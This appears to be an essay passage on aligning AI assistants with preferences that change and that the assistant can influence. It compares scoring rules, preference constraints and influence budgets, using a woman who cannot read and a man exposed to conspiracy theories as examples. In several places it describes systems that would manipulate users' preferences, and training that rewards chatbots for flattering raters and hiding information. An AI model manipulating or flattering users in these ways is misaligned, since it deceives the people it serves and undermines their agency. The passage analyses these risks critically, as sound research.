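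Suppose Ruth's past, present and future selves all rate skipping the class at 0. When she was seven and watched her brother leave for school, she would have rated a class at 5. She now rates it at −6, and if she attended she would come to rate it at 8. Weighting these three ratings by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives the class a score of 1 − 3 + 2.4 = 0.4, just enough to recommend it. If her seven-year-old self gets no weight and the other two weights keep their proportions, the score falls to −0.75, and Ruth should stay at home.

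Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any such averaging raises difficult questions about the weights. They also object that it treats a person as a series of moments and ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. Another problem arises when a machine can change people. Ruth will love the class only if she attends, and the average counts her enthusiasm in full however she acquired it, so a drug that made her adore lessons would score as well as a gifted teacher.

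### A decision model with changing rewards

Researchers usually describe a machine's task with a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the machine can take, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) that gives the reward for each step. The machine looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

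*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Ruth at 20 and Ruth at 21 can now give the same event different scores, and the model doesn't specify which score counts. The paper calls the situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every θ she could come to have.

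The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose score counts. A three-month version of Ruth's case shows how they differ. Each month, the assistant either encourages her to study or leaves her alone. Leaving her alone scores 0 whichever preferences she has. A month of encouragement scores −100 by her present preferences. After the first month of encouragement, she has new preferences, and by those another month scores +100. She keeps the new preferences for as long as the encouragement lasts. Without encouragement, her present preferences don't change.

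| Rule | Preferences that count | Score for encouraging Ruth | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has each month | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Encourage |
| Final | Those she ends with | +300 | Encourage |
| Initial | Those she starts with | −300 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | −300 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has each month, provided the assistant doesn't alter their course | Not permitted | Leave alone |
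| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one month ahead | −100 | Leave alone |
| Privileged | Those the designers consider correct | +300 or −300 | Depends on the designers |
| Unambiguous desirability | All she could come to have, each with a veto | −300 by her present preferences | Leave alone |

Under real-time scoring, any change in preferences counts as good if it leads to higher rewards soon enough, and recommender systems that maximise clicks over the long run work in roughly this way. The paper proves a general version of this for simple settings in which a change of preferences is permanent. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that optimises over a long enough period will cause the change.

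Final scoring gives a machine even more freedom, because people's initial preferences don't count. A common way of training chatbots resembles it. People compare finished answers, and training favours the kind they rate higher. This gives a chatbot an incentive to win raters over by any means, including flattery and hiding information.

Initial scoring protects Ruth from pressure but could produce lock-in. If she grew curious on her own, the assistant would still withhold its help, because that is what she originally would have wanted. The rule can even push people away from their initial preferences. In an example the paper adapts from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates the life, and then keeps him writing poetry.

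The natural-shifts rule lets people grow, and the third algorithm in the earlier news feed simulation used a version of it. But it rules out helping anyone improve beyond what would have happened anyway, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist, and it can still produce the unhappy poet. A stricter rule forbids any departure from the natural course, and in most of the paper's examples it prevents the AI system from doing anything.

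A myopic system, which considers only short-term results, can't carry out schemes that take time. But it also can't account for the trust it will lose tomorrow by showing users clickbait today. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Serving a privileged set of preferences works well if the designers choose the right set, but the rule was supposed to settle that choice and instead leaves it to them. The veto rule guarantees that no version of the person does worse than if the system did nothing, but doing nothing is often the only option it permits.

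The two rules that encourage Ruth to learn to read also favor exposing a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. In the paper's main example, a system can expose Bob to these theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, becomes a conspiracy theorist, and scores each later one at +100. Ruth's scores are the same, so any formula that uses only those scores must treat the two alike. The paper acknowledges that retelling an example without altering its mathematics can make the same influence look desirable.

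A richer model could separate Bob's case from Ruth's. People in the current model can't express meta-preferences directly, and the paper suggests letting a reward function evaluate the change from one state of mind to another. Bob could then object to anything that misleads him, while Ruth might accept honest teaching. The model also assumes that designers know every θ and how each action changes it. Real designers don't, but the paper argues that this strengthens its conclusion, because the choice remains hard even with full knowledge. It offers some hope by noting that people manage to help each other acceptably without a general theory of how to do so.

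### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. They argue that training already works somewhat like this, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

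The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the user's values develop through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people's interests.

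Such an assistant would probably tell Ruth what the class teaches, ask what puts her off, and help with whatever she decides. If she said her father would be furious, it might help her think about how to talk to him. It wouldn't enrol her or keep bringing the class up, but it also wouldn't hide later opportunities because she had once said no. This fits most people's idea of a tactful friend. The approach gives less guidance on how often to raise the subject again, and it relies on a distinction between developing someone's values and manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to draw that distinction.

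### Governing how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on the changing-reward model but criticise its veto rule, which they expect would often recommend inaction. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they try to limit the forms it takes. Their system estimates what would be good for a person over time and pursues it within five constraints. They call these constraints meta-preferences, although designers would write them in whether or not the user had stated them.

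Two of the constraints concern the person's relation to herself. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. An assistant shouldn't put these layers in conflict for long, and the person should still endorse how things went when she looks back at the end. The second requirement has the same weakness as final scoring, because the assistant has partly shaped the person who looks back. Ruth might be equally glad of her choice whether or not she had studied.

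An assistant also shouldn't worsen factual errors that shape someone's preferences, and it may correct them where the evidence is good. Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken folk theories can shape students' preferences about education, and that correcting the mistakes changes those preferences. If Ruth believes that adults can't learn to read, the assistant should tell her that they can. Correcting factual errors may be the easiest form of influence to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to judge her values.

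A fourth constraint requires the assistant to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish what the machine decides from how its designers present it. For example, a designer could have the phone display each word of a letter as the assistant reads it aloud. Ruth would get the help she asked for and might learn to read a little without attending a class.

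The remaining constraint sets a budget for influence. At each moment, the designers compare the person's expected preferences with those she would have under some baseline, and they add up the gaps:

total influence = sum over time of the gap between θ with the assistant and θ under the baseline

Suppose Ruth's interest in studying would stay at 2 out of 10 without the assistant, but would rise to 5 and stay there for a year with it. The gap is 3 points in each of 12 months, which uses 36 points of the budget. A craze that raised her interest from 2 to 10 for two months would use only 16. A second limit, on the gap at any one time, could rule out the craze, but the budget itself restricts lasting changes the most, and those are the changes a good teacher hopes for.

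The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the comparison could be with a human tutor. If a tutor would also have raised Ruth's interest to 5, the assistant has used none of its budget. But this comparison assumes that Ruth ought to have a tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination, and that protecting someone's agency may then require intervention. Ruth's upbringing looks like such a case, but we can't use their formulas to identify it as one without first judging that the upbringing wronged her.

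### Who decides for Ruth?

Kanwal and Tran specify neither the baseline nor the size of the budget in their scheme, so much of that judgment falls to whoever chooses them. An engineer at a distant company could end up deciding how far a village woman may change her mind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, though not necessarily with equal say. For some harms, the people most at risk could have the most influence, or all the weight could go to whoever objects most strongly. That would give women like Ruth more say than their fathers. But if those women grew up expecting no schooling, they might agree that assistants shouldn't discuss it with girls, and the negotiation would reproduce the adaptive preference it was meant to correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive, and they favour standards that nobody could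 reasonably reject. The villagers might be unable to justify the ban to a girl who wanted to learn. But somebody would still have to judge which objections are reasonable, and in practice that could again be the company.

Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think each party can often run its own system without great loss, as long as the effects on others are small. In Ruth's house, the phone belongs to the family and her brother chose the settings. If he told the assistant never to mention classes, it would be following its owner's preferences, and Ruth might never learn that there were classes she could accept or refuse. At the least, she would need to know what he had told it to leave out and be able to ask about it without his permission.
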